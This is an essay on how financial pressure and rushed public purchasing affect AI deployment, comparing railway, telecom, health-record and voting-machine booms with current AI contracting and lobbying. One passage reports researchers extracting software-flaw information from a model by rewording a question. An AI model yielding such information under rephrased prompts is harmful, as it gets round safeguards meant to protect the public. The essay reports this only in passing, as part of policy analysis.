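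Financial pressure is less likely to harm safety at AI developers with plenty of cash, as several have. Most of these studies concern firms that were indebted, in distress or suddenly short of money. In Rose's data, the connection between profits and accidents was weakest for the largest airlines. If that is because large airlines are inspected more closely, however, an AI developer's size would protect the public only where someone inspects its systems. The small vendors that build on a developer's model are much more like the airlines and nursing homes where researchers found harm.

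The research on profit forecasts is more relevant to a cash-rich developer than the research on debt. Caskey and Ozel's findings suggest that a listed developer such as Anthropic would be most tempted to cut safety spending in quarters when doing so could help it just reach a target. But the firms they studied were trying to meet profit forecasts, and investors in AI developers care at least as much about sales growth, which safety cuts don't increase.

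In the older industries, safety is a large running cost. Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, equal to 32% of its overheads. Testing a model on a few thousand old disability claims would cost an AI developer very little by comparison. Skipping the test would save almost no money but would bring in revenue months earlier. None of these studies measured whether firms under pressure launch products too soon, so they are better evidence that pressure affects safety in general than that it leads to premature deployment.

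The effects are also modest. The benefits agency from the first section should test before deploying whenever the chance that a system is harmful exceeds about 6%. Suppose financing pressure on the vendor raised that chance by 12% in relative terms, about the largest effect that Cohn and Wardlaw or Gupta and colleagues found. This would change the agency's best decision only if the chance had started between about 5.5% and 6.1%. But if many agencies deployed such systems without testing them, the total expected harm would be 12% higher.

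## Earlier technology booms and rushed public purchasing

Investors have poured money into new technologies ahead of demand several times since the 1830s, and people on both sides of the argument about AI cite those booms. The comparison mixes two questions: whether investment booms build more than customers will pay for, and whether vendors and public money have together pushed poorly tested systems into sensitive work. The railway and telecom booms help with the first question, but governments were not the main customers in either. Electronic health records and voting machines, which American public bodies bought in a hurry, are better cases for the second.

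### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's railways, but each company needed Parliament's permission before it could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) calculated that spending the same share of the US economy would have come to more than $1 trillion. The US economy has roughly doubled in dollar terms since then, so the figure would now be above $2 trillion. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI-related capital spending in 2026.

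The trains worked, but passenger and freight traffic fell far short of the forecasts. Odlyzko argues that for years investors ignored trustworthy figures showing that demand would be too low. The novelist Charlotte Brontë's £50 shares in one northern line rose to £120, then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Parliament approved only 8 miles of new line in 1850. Yet companies spent more on construction that year than in any year before 1845, because an unfinished line would earn nothing.

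Britain's railway boom left the country with a network that the *Economist* in 1855 called an honour to the country but "commercially" a great failure. The benefits of a new technology often go to its users more than its owners. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that Britain's network was badly designed and still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its lines centrally.

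Parliament's scrutiny did little to slow the railway boom. Parliament held long hearings on each line, mostly to protect landowners, and still approved more than 9,000 miles in four years. George Hudson, a member of Parliament who ran four of the country's largest railway companies, paid dividends to existing shareholders with money he had raised from new ones.

### Telecom companies that bought on credit from their suppliers

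A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to new competitors as internet use was growing rapidly. Carriers spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks, and the miles of fibre in the ground grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to a presentation by Odlyzko. One of the boom's most destructive myths, he writes, was that internet traffic doubled every three months.

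Many new carriers could not afford the equipment, so manufacturers lent them the money. By September 2000, Lucent had promised customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Lucent's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), states that some customers would not consider a supplier that offered no finance. Cisco did almost no such lending before 2000 but had lent about $340 million by May of that year, according to the magazine *CFO*. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* describes some industrial companies as among the most reckless lenders of the boom.

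Telecom equipment makers lent heavily to financially weak customers. Lucent extended $2 billion in financing to Winstar, a young carrier, and Cisco extended $500 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Lucent had planned to sell its loans to banks and investors, but it warned that weak demand might force it to keep them longer. By September 2001, customers had drawn $3.0 billion from Lucent, which had set aside $2.1 billion, or 70% of that amount, for expected losses.

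Lucent's revenue then fell by 26% in one year and 42% in the next, a total of 57%, partly because it had sold some businesses (*Annual Report 2002*, 2002). Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of goods, dropped from at least 40% to about 10% in 2001. One reason was that Lucent had to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales. AI developers now face the same operating leverage on a larger scale.

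Telephone companies' total revenue was still growing while their suppliers' sales fell, because the companies stopped buying equipment they did not need. The fibre stayed in the ground and became essential to the internet, although Chicago Booth points out that many of its first owners did not survive financially. Lucent had to lend its customers money itself, whereas Nvidia pays out on its guarantees for cloud companies only if their income falls short.

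After the telecom crash, Lucent concentrated on about 30 large, established phone companies and began closing offices or cutting staff in about 40 of the 60 countries where it operated. A supplier that pursued financially weak customers during a boom may prefer the safest ones once demand falls. If AI developers behaved the same way, a fall in business demand would make governments more attractive to them. One equipment maker is weak evidence for that, and Lucent's safe customers were phone companies that already knew how to test its products.

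### Perez's scheme and the objections to it

The economist Carlota Perez argued in a 2002 book that technological revolutions follow a common pattern lasting about half a century. In the installation period, investors fund new infrastructure and new firms far ahead of demand. A crash follows, and governments often respond with new rules. In the deployment period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and produces most of its benefits. She identified five such revolutions since the 1770s, including railways and information technology.

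Her scheme explains why a boom can ruin investors and still leave something useful behind. It also offers a hopeful reading of AI, in which an early crash would come before the real gains. But railway history fits it badly. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) shows that the wildly speculative British railway mania of the 1830s eventually made money for its investors. Share prices fell in 1837, but the lines that companies had started during the boom turned out to be profitable, which helped persuade people to buy shares in the 1840s.

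Britain had another railway boom in the 1860s, when, on Perez's account, the technology should have been spreading calmly. Odlyzko estimates that the booms of the 1840s and 1860s each absorbed 15% to 20% of a year's national income. He told Harford that the 1860s were a disaster for investors. One technology had three booms with different results, and investors did not learn caution from the crash of the 1840s. Other countries built railways with heavy state involvement, which suggests that a speculative bubble was not necessary.

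The scheme helps little in dating the AI boom either. If AI belongs to the information technology revolution, that revolution's installation crash came in 2000, and AI should now be in the period of wide use. If AI is a new revolution, the crash is still ahead. Wang and Chen, who draw on Perez, find real revenue behind the largest chip and cloud companies but bubble-like prices for some start-ups, speculative data centres and private AI developers.

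Even a correct theory of booms would not settle how they affect public services. Overbuilt railways cost shareholders their savings but did not cause ministries to run untested trains.

### Health records bought against a deadline

Electronic health record systems store patients' charts and send doctors' orders to pharmacies and laboratories. The HITECH Act, passed in February 2009 during a deep recession, offered US hospitals and doctors money to adopt them. A doctor could receive up to nearly $64,000 over several years for making "meaningful use" of a system certified under the government's programme. Those without a certified system by the end of 2014 faced cuts to their Medicare payments, according to the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank critical of the scheme. The agency that runs Medicare, CMS (2018), recorded $37.9 billion of incentive payments between January 2011 and August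 2018.

The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the incentive payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, such as those outside acute care, annual growth rose only from 0.1 to 3.3 points, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The difference suggests that the payments added nearly 8 points a year, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

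A slower rollout would have kept many hospitals on paper for longer. At 3.2 points a year, adoption would have taken until about 2035 to rise from 9% in 2008 to the 96% that hospitals reached within a decade. The 9% figure overstates how much was still on paper, because it appears to count only hospitals with a fairly complete system. *Pre-pandemic assessment*, a study of individual functions such as medication lists and doctors' notes, found average adoption of 36% in 2009 and 91% in 2019.

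The speed left little time for testing. KFF Health News' *Death By 1,000 Clicks*, an investigation with Fortune, drew on interviews with more than 100 people, including officials who had run the programme. John Halamka, a hospital executive who had served on its standards committees, said vendors had 18 months to turn a regulation into a usable product and "that's too fast". Farzad Mostashari, who later led the federal office in charge, said a useful nationwide system was impossible in the time available, but the government needed to spend money quickly to revive the economy.

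Vendors also had reason to hurry, because hospitals rarely change their records system once it is installed and a late vendor could lose a customer for many years. Glen Tullman, who led the vendor Allscripts until 2012, recalled that companies saw a one-time chance to win market share and planned to "go back and fix it" afterwards. The industry grew from about $2 billion a year to $13 billion.

### What the safety evidence shows

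KFF Health News found thousands of reports of deaths, injuries and near misses involving these systems. The analytics firm Quantros logged 18,000 safety events between 2007 and 2018, of which 3% harmed a patient and seven ended in death. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because reporting was mostly voluntary and some vendors' contracts discouraged customers from speaking out. Paper charts also caused deaths, through misread handwriting and missing pages, and in a 2018 poll 60% of doctors said electronic records had improved care.

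A better measure is a test that hospitals run on their own live systems. Staff enter invented patients and order drugs that would harm them, mostly copying orders that injured or killed real people. The score is the share of these orders that set off a warning. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018.

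| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| All basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| All advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs unsafe with the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Records systems got safer during the rush but still missed about a third of dangerous orders after nine years. Scores probably kept rising afterwards. Among hospitals using one vendor's drug database, the average rose from 61.1% in 2017 to 68.8% in 2019, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. The national average may also understate progress, because the 157 hospitals that volunteered for the test in 2009 may have been more careful than most of the 1,812 that took it in 2018. But hospitals that never took the test may be worse than these figures suggest.

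The most useful finding for public buyers is that vendor choice explained only about 10% of the difference between hospitals' scores. Each of the nine leading products scored perfectly in at least one hospital. Hospitals customised their software, so a product's certificate could be weak evidence that the system was safe on a particular ward. Hospitals that relied on the certificate had not answered the first of the four questions about premature deployment, which is whether the system has been tested on the actual task and population. Few could have answered the second, because most did not know how often their paper systems had missed the same errors.

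### Sixteen drug codes

Before a vendor could sell a system under the programme, the system had to pass tests by an independent body that the government accredited and the vendor paid. The certifiers checked whether the software could do certain things, such as look up any drug by a standard code.

The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes how eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, allegedly got around the drug-code test by typing the 16 tested codes directly into its software, which could not search the full database. The government also alleged that the software did not always record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug combinations, and that the company paid customers to promote it. In a Vermont case, a doctor ordered a head scan for a woman with severe headaches, but the order never reached the laboratory, according to the government's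 court filings. She died of a brain aneurysm about two months later.

The government learned of the problems from a technician who had helped install the software at New York's Rikers Island jail and who sued in 2011. The company settled six years later while denying wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required it to pay for five years of outside supervision of its software, give customers updated versions for free and let them move their data to another vendor at no charge. KFF Health News reported a similar settlement of just over $57 million with another vendor, Greenway Health. Federal auditors separately estimated that Medicare had paid more than $729 million in subsidies to doctors and hospitals that did not qualify.

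Financing pressure explains little of this. eClinicalWorks, a private company with no outside shareholders and still run by three of its founders, joined the same race as Allscripts, which was publicly traded. Classen and colleagues kept the vendors anonymous, so their data cannot show whether publicly traded companies sold less safe systems than private ones.

### Voting machines without paper

After the 2000 presidential election, Florida officials spent weeks trying to interpret half-punched ballot cards. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of October 2002, which gave states more than $3 billion. States that took money to replace punch-card and lever machines had to replace them by the November 2004 election, or by the first federal election of 2006 if they obtained a waiver. By January 2006, every polling place also needed at least one machine that voters with disabilities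 could use. Many counties bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory, leaving no paper ballots to recount.

Congress set up a commission to oversee standards for voting machines, but its members took office only in December 2003. They adopted new guidelines in December 2005, weeks before the deadline and after most states had bought their machines. Until then, laboratories tested machines against older, voluntary standards. The vendors paid the laboratories, which did not publish their reports. In 2006 the commission refused interim accreditation to Ciber, one of the main laboratories, which could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

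An early warning came in July 2003, when computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined code from Diebold voting machines and found that a voter with a forged smart card could vote many times. Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that the researchers had ignored the safeguards at polling stations. Maryland, which had just agreed to buy the machines, ordered its own review. That review also found serious risks, but the state went ahead with the purchase after asking for changes.

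The best-documented failures involved lost votes rather than hacking. In November 2004, a voting machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost 4,438 votes, which could not be recovered because there was no paper copy. Two years later, more than 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, showed no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Federal investigators found no sign of a machine fault, and a confusing screen layout was the more likely cause. But without paper ballots, nobody could check what the voters had intended.

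Florida decided in 2007 to return to paper ballots and set aside about $28 million for new equipment. Maryland's legislature voted for paper the same year, but the state could not find the money and kept using machines it no longer trusted until 2016. Maryland therefore failed the last of the four questions, whether an agency can switch a system off and go back.

Diebold mainly made cash machines and earned only a small part of its income from elections, so it did not need voting contracts to survive. Congress set the deadline for buying voting machines, as it did for health record systems.

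### What an expiring subsidy does to a buyer

The decision rule from the first section shows why dates matter so much. If a subsidy S will expire before a test ends, an agency that tests first loses it, and immediate deployment pays whenever

(1 − p)·b·N·T + S > p·(h·N·T + L)

Without a subsidy, the benefits agency in the earlier example should test first if the chance of harm is above about 6%. If waiting would lose it a $5 million subsidy, it can accept a chance of harm of up to 16%, or up to 27% for a $10 million subsidy. By the previous section's estimate, financing pressure on the vendor matters far less to the decision.

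The subsidy changes the decision only because the agency keeps the money even if the system turns out to be harmful. For taxpayers the subsidy is a transfer, so the sensible limit for the country stays at 6%. If the agency could claim the money after the test, S would appear on both sides of the comparison and the agency's limit would also stay at 6%. Congress could have paid hospitals for scoring well on the simulated drug orders and still encouraged them to buy.

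### Which parallels with AI hold

Short purchasing windows are the strongest parallel. The $1 offers to US agencies lasted a year, so an agency that ran long tests first would have lost part of the discount period. The pressure was weaker than in 2009, because an agency that declined missed a bargain, whereas a hospital that waited lost a large subsidy and later had its Medicare payments cut.

Vendors also still pay many of the people who check their products. Cloud software sold to US agencies normally passes a security review by an assessor that the vendor hires. The review covers data protection, not whether a model gives claimants the right answer. The 16 drug codes show the risk of relying on any fixed test. A model can do well on public exam questions because similar questions were in its training data. A buyer that keeps its own test cases secret avoids this problem at little expense.

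Rails and fibre remained useful for decades after their first owners went bankrupt, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. The buildings and power connections would last longer. A crash in AI would therefore leave less cheap capacity for public services than the telecom crash did, unless the trained models survived and somebody paid to run them.

AI developers also already have large sales, whereas many railway companies in the 1840s sold shares before carrying any passengers. Those sales make a complete collapse less likely but don't fully protect the developers. Lucent had sales of about $38 billion in 1999, and its revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

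Odlyzko told Harford that the railway analogy also fails because the Victorians understood what trains were for. A records system or voting machine has a definite job too, so a buyer can specify in advance what counts as an error. Agencies buy general chatbots before deciding what staff will use them for, so nobody can test the chatbots on those tasks before the purchase.

Congress funded the earlier rushes by paying hospitals and counties to buy quickly, and the money went to vendors. With their $1 offers, AI developers instead gave up nearly all the income from the contracts, which makes sense for a company only if it expects something more valuable from governments later.

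## What developers want from governments, and how they lobby for it

The US government is one of the world's largest customers. Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026), citing Bloomberg Government, reported that federal contract spending was on course to pass $1 trillion for the first time in fiscal 2026. AI contracts account for less than 1% of that.

### How much the government pays for AI

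*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza for the Brookings Institution, found that agencies had legally committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts, up from $675 million in 2024. The potential value of the contracts, the most that agencies could spend under them, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Most of that potential value is in contracts that pay only for what agencies order or for the contractor's costs, so vendors cannot count on receiving it.

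The Defense Department dominates these figures, with 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for every other agency. The Department of Health and Human Services had $138 million and NASA had $45 million, according to Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. If vendors are hurrying AI into hospitals and benefits offices, federal contract values barely show it. But these values would miss some of it, because the states run unemployment insurance and most of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and a $1 licence adds almost nothing to a spending total.

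Little of the defence money goes straight to AI developers. The leading vendors named by Dawson and colleagues are Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, all contractors or software companies that do not sell a leading general model of their own. Some pass part of the money on to a developer whose model they use. The direct deals are small. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the full $200 million would equal roughly 26 hours of its sales, and about two days of OpenAI's.

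| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of each developer's 2025 defence contract | 0.2 |
| Potential value of AI contracts at all civilian agencies | 1.1 |
| Federal money obligated to AI contracts | 7.2 |
| Anthropic's compute commitments for the year to September 2027 | 69.8 |
| Potential value of all federal AI contracts | 91.8 |
| Total commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI | about 1,560 |

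If Anthropic won every federal AI contract and collected all the obligated money in one year, it could pay about a tenth of its compute bill for that year. The potential value of all the contracts is 6% of what the two developers have promised their suppliers.

Direct federal revenue cannot explain why a developer short of cash would court Washington in 2025 or 2026. The best argument for taking government sales seriously is their growth rate, because investors pay for growth as well as current sales. But obligations would reach about $77 billion by 2028 only if they grew tenfold again, and contractors would still keep much of the money.

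### What governments have besides money for software

A government can be worth far more to a developer as a lawmaker, a landlord or a guarantor than as a customer.

Having a government as a customer helps a developer sell to others. Companies call such a well-known buyer a reference customer, and a cautious bank or hospital may be reassured that a defence ministry uses the same product. Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence that a dispute with a government may also deter other buyers. Nolan reports that the company warned its quarrel with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

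A long federal contract can also help a developer borrow, since lenders look mainly at the customer and few customers are safer than the US Treasury. In OpenAI's submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, supported "government offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure. He argued that offtake, a promise to buy what a project produces, would give the government the compute it needs and "signal to markets that the demand will be there".

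That sentence is strong evidence for the third link in the chain, from urgency to governments as customers, because a developer asked for public purchasing partly for its effect on investors. But the request concerned computing capacity, and a government could buy a great deal of compute without using a model on disability claims.

If federal backing cut the interest rate on $100 billion of AI borrowing by 2.25 percentage points, the gap between the rates on CoreWeave's March and May loans, borrowers would save $2.25 billion in the first year. That is more than ten times the ceiling of one of the 2025 defence contracts.

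In a second letter, dated 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) asked the White House to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, makers of AI servers and parts for the power grid. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) gives the rate as 35%. OpenAI and its partners had announced $500 billion of data centres under the name Stargate. If all of that spending qualified, the credit would be worth $175 billion, about 24 times the federal money obligated to AI contracts. The credit would go first to the owners of the buildings, and OpenAI would benefit to the extent that they lowered its rent.

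Developers also need electricity, and governments control permits, transmission lines and sometimes the power itself. The same letter called for the country to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, up from the 51 gigawatts added in 2024. At a 10-gigawatt data centre project in southern Ohio, the US government controls the power, which Japan is paying for under a trade deal. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was helping to decide who would get it. OpenAI was among the most interested companies, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him.

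### The word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to finance its chips and data centres. She said a backstop could lower the cost of financing and increase how much of a project a company can fund with debt. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

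A made-up example shows why a finance chief would like a federal loan guarantee. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders put up 70% at 9% interest, and shareholders, who want a 20% return, put up the rest. The capital costs $1.23 billion a year. With a guarantee, lenders might put up 90% at 5%, and the yearly cost would fall to $650 million. The government would pay nothing at the start, but if the project had a one in ten chance of failing and lenders could then recover half their money, taxpayers would face an expected loss of $450 million.

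Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". She had meant that industry and government both had to help expand the country's industrial capacity. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that the country had at least five leading model companies, so others would replace one that failed, according to Truthout's *Has OpenAI Become “Too Big to Fail”?*.

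Altman's denial is hard to reconcile with the March submission, which listed offtake, guarantees, tax credits and loans as ways to get enough capital into AI infrastructure and mentioned data centres in the same passage. The submission did present these measures as ideas that the administration had already proposed. The narrower October letter asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for makers of copper, electrical steel, transformers and other supplies, and sought help for data centres through the tax credit.

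Senator Elizabeth Warren blurred this distinction in a letter of 18 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its commercial data centres, whereas OpenAI's October letter had asked for that money for its suppliers. She also suspected that OpenAI might be tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to rescue it, and she asked the White House whether anyone there had discussed a backstop with an AI company. Her evidence for a deliberate strategy was mainly OpenAI's requests, its losses and its interlinked deals.

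After a public request caused an outcry, OpenAI found private credit support from a supplier, Nvidia. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a backstop of about $250 billion for the Ohio project, whose total cost could exceed $500 billion. OpenAI needed the help because, as an unprofitable private company, it had no investment-grade credit rating. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that by late August Nvidia had cut its proposed initial commitment to less than $120 billion. Washington's role concerned the electricity, and a cabinet member still had a say over whether the project could go ahead with OpenAI as the tenant.

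### What the companies asked for

Developers' March 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan can be compared because the developers were answering the same question. Just Security, a legal and policy site, found that contributors converged on energy, export controls and a federal override of state AI laws.

In its submission, OpenAI called federal use of AI "unacceptably low" and proposed a faster route through FedRAMP, the security review for cloud software sold to agencies. It said the review took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. The proposal would let agencies try products on real data under a temporary waiver and get new tools about a year earlier. Whether this would weaken safeguards depends on how agencies use that year. FedRAMP covers only data protection, so a benefits agency could spend the year testing the model on its own cases, or it could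 treat the waiver as permission to use the tool without that testing.

OpenAI's proposal included a weak criterion for the fast route. A model could qualify partly by ranking in the top 20 on a recognised evaluation, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. An agency could learn almost nothing from that ranking about how well the model would handle the agency's own cases. The proposal also listed several security criteria, and OpenAI still expected agencies to carry out standard checks before actual use.

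Google wanted agencies to "lead by example in AI adoption" and to buy from several suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It also wanted a federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic also asked for faster government adoption, as well as 50 gigawatts of power, tighter export controls and a stronger government institute for testing models, according to Covarrubias's summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025). When America's AI Action Plan came out, Anthropic welcomed its proposals on infrastructure and federal adoption (*Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*).

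All three developers therefore wanted the government to adopt AI sooner, although Google has ample profits from other businesses and OpenAI was losing money heavily, so financing pressure isn't needed to explain that request. It better explains OpenAI's interest in guarantees and credit. Covarrubias's summary of the Anthropic submission doesn't mention guarantees or credit.

### State laws and election money

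OpenAI sought lighter state regulation. Its March submission counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily worked with federal testers be protected from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, citing California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Its October letter repeated the idea but accepted that states could usefully experiment with child safety rules. Laws like SB 1047 deal with catastrophic misuse and liability, so overriding them would have little direct effect on a welfare office. The effect would be larger if Congress also overrode state rules on automated decisions.

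On 11 December 2025, the president signed an order curbing state regulation of AI. OpenAI had noted in its submission that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, which limits what such an order can do.

Anthropic took a different position in California, endorsing SB 53 in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded opposing sides in elections. In August 2025 Brockman, giving as an individual, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards.

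Ordinary lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Each sum is less than the company earned in an hour in the third quarter of 2026. At that price, a developer would lobby with or without a funding deadline.

### The fight over a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a rule on AI purchases in June 2026 and received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), commenters mainly objected to duties that included following "unbiased AI principles", preventing people at the AI provider from reading government content, and disclosing the intermediate steps behind a model's answer. A contractor would have to pass such duties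 down to the model's developer.

Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that the GSA had no authority to make rules for the whole government and that a platform provider cannot be held responsible for a model it does not control. Nvidia objected that the rule would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and could not comply. Microsoft raised similar concerns. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, warned that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force a commercial provider to reveal how its model works. Some companies said they might sell to agencies through other channels.

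These companies were asking for less responsibility, and they had a fair point about control, since a contractor that downloads a free model cannot make its publisher sign anything. But the agency still needs someone to take responsibility for errors. If neither the publisher nor the platform provider does, the agency has to do all the testing itself or go without it.

A vendor's incentives depend more on its share of the harm from errors than on its borrowing costs. In the earlier example, borrowing at 16% raised the highest chance of harm that a secure vendor would accept from 6.7% to only 7.8%. If a contract instead cut the vendor's share of the harm from a quarter to a tenth, that limit would rise to about 17%. Microsoft and Nvidia resisted the clause even though they are among the most profitable companies in the world. An agency that worried only about vendors with weak finances would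 miss how liability terms affect profitable ones.

### Why lobbying does not prove influence

The federal government adopted AI faster after developers asked it to, but there is good evidence that officials already wanted this, so lobbying may not have caused the change. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that three successive administrations have made federal use of AI a priority.

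OpenAI asked for a faster FedRAMP on 13 March 2025. Eleven days later the GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a faster and more automated version of the review, which OpenAI praised in its October letter. The reform was probably already under way when OpenAI asked, because an agency does not normally design one like it in eleven days.

Contract counts show the same pattern. Denford and colleagues found 472 federal AI contracts in 2022, 961 in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. The number doubled in the first two years, mostly under President Biden's cautious rules, and rose by 81% in the next two. The contracts' potential value, however, rose twentyfold after 2024, with almost all of the increase in defence.

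Denford and colleagues describe a change in how officials treat risk. Under Biden, agencies had to manage AI's risks before adopting it. Under Trump, the main aim is to adopt it quickly and compete with China, and reviewers mostly try to remove obstacles. On the council of agency AI chiefs, the share of members who had come from another government post rose from 19% under Biden to 89% under Trump. An administration with these priorities would have welcomed the developers' requests even if the companies had no debts.

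Lobbying records are also an imperfect measure of influence because companies spend most where they expect a fight. A firm may spend heavily and still lose to strong opposition, or spend nothing because it already has what it wants. Better evidence would be officials dropping their opposition to a request after a company pressed for it, or a rule that repeated a company's wording. The request on the public record that went furthest beyond stated policy was the backstop for data centres, which the White House publicly rejected within days.

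### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented clash between a developer and a government customer began with a developer that wanted tighter limits on use than its customer did.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's Claude models, partly through Palantir. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude had helped in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted a contract that allowed use for any lawful purpose.

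Both sides had serious reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. In this case the vendor itself was objecting to premature deployment, in the sense used here. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

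The department's spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a company dictate how it made operational decisions. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, unlike a supplier, which answers to its board. Commanders also need to know that a disagreement over terms will not cut off their software in the middle of an operation.

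The two sides thus disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether existing law was enough to stop it from doing what it should not. Anthropic's limits mattered a great deal if the law was not enough, but otherwise they barely restricted the department.

Anthropic refused to drop them. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

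*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one provider. Relying on a single supplier for military software is unwise whatever one thinks of the dispute. But by that figure, up to a third of the work still ran on a supplier that the department had called a security risk more than three months earlier.

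In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

In June, in a separate dispute about cyber risk, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying. Press reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, who had found that they could get information about software flaws out of Fable by rewording a question. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, and it also sells competing models. Anthropic called the flaw in Fable minor and said rival models could do the same.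 The government later lifted the restrictions.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February actions and of "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It added that selling to government agencies carries extra risk because officials may change their view of the company. The shares still sold above the expected price range in November, so investors evidently either did not expect the dispute to do lasting damage or thought Anthropic's growth outweighed it.

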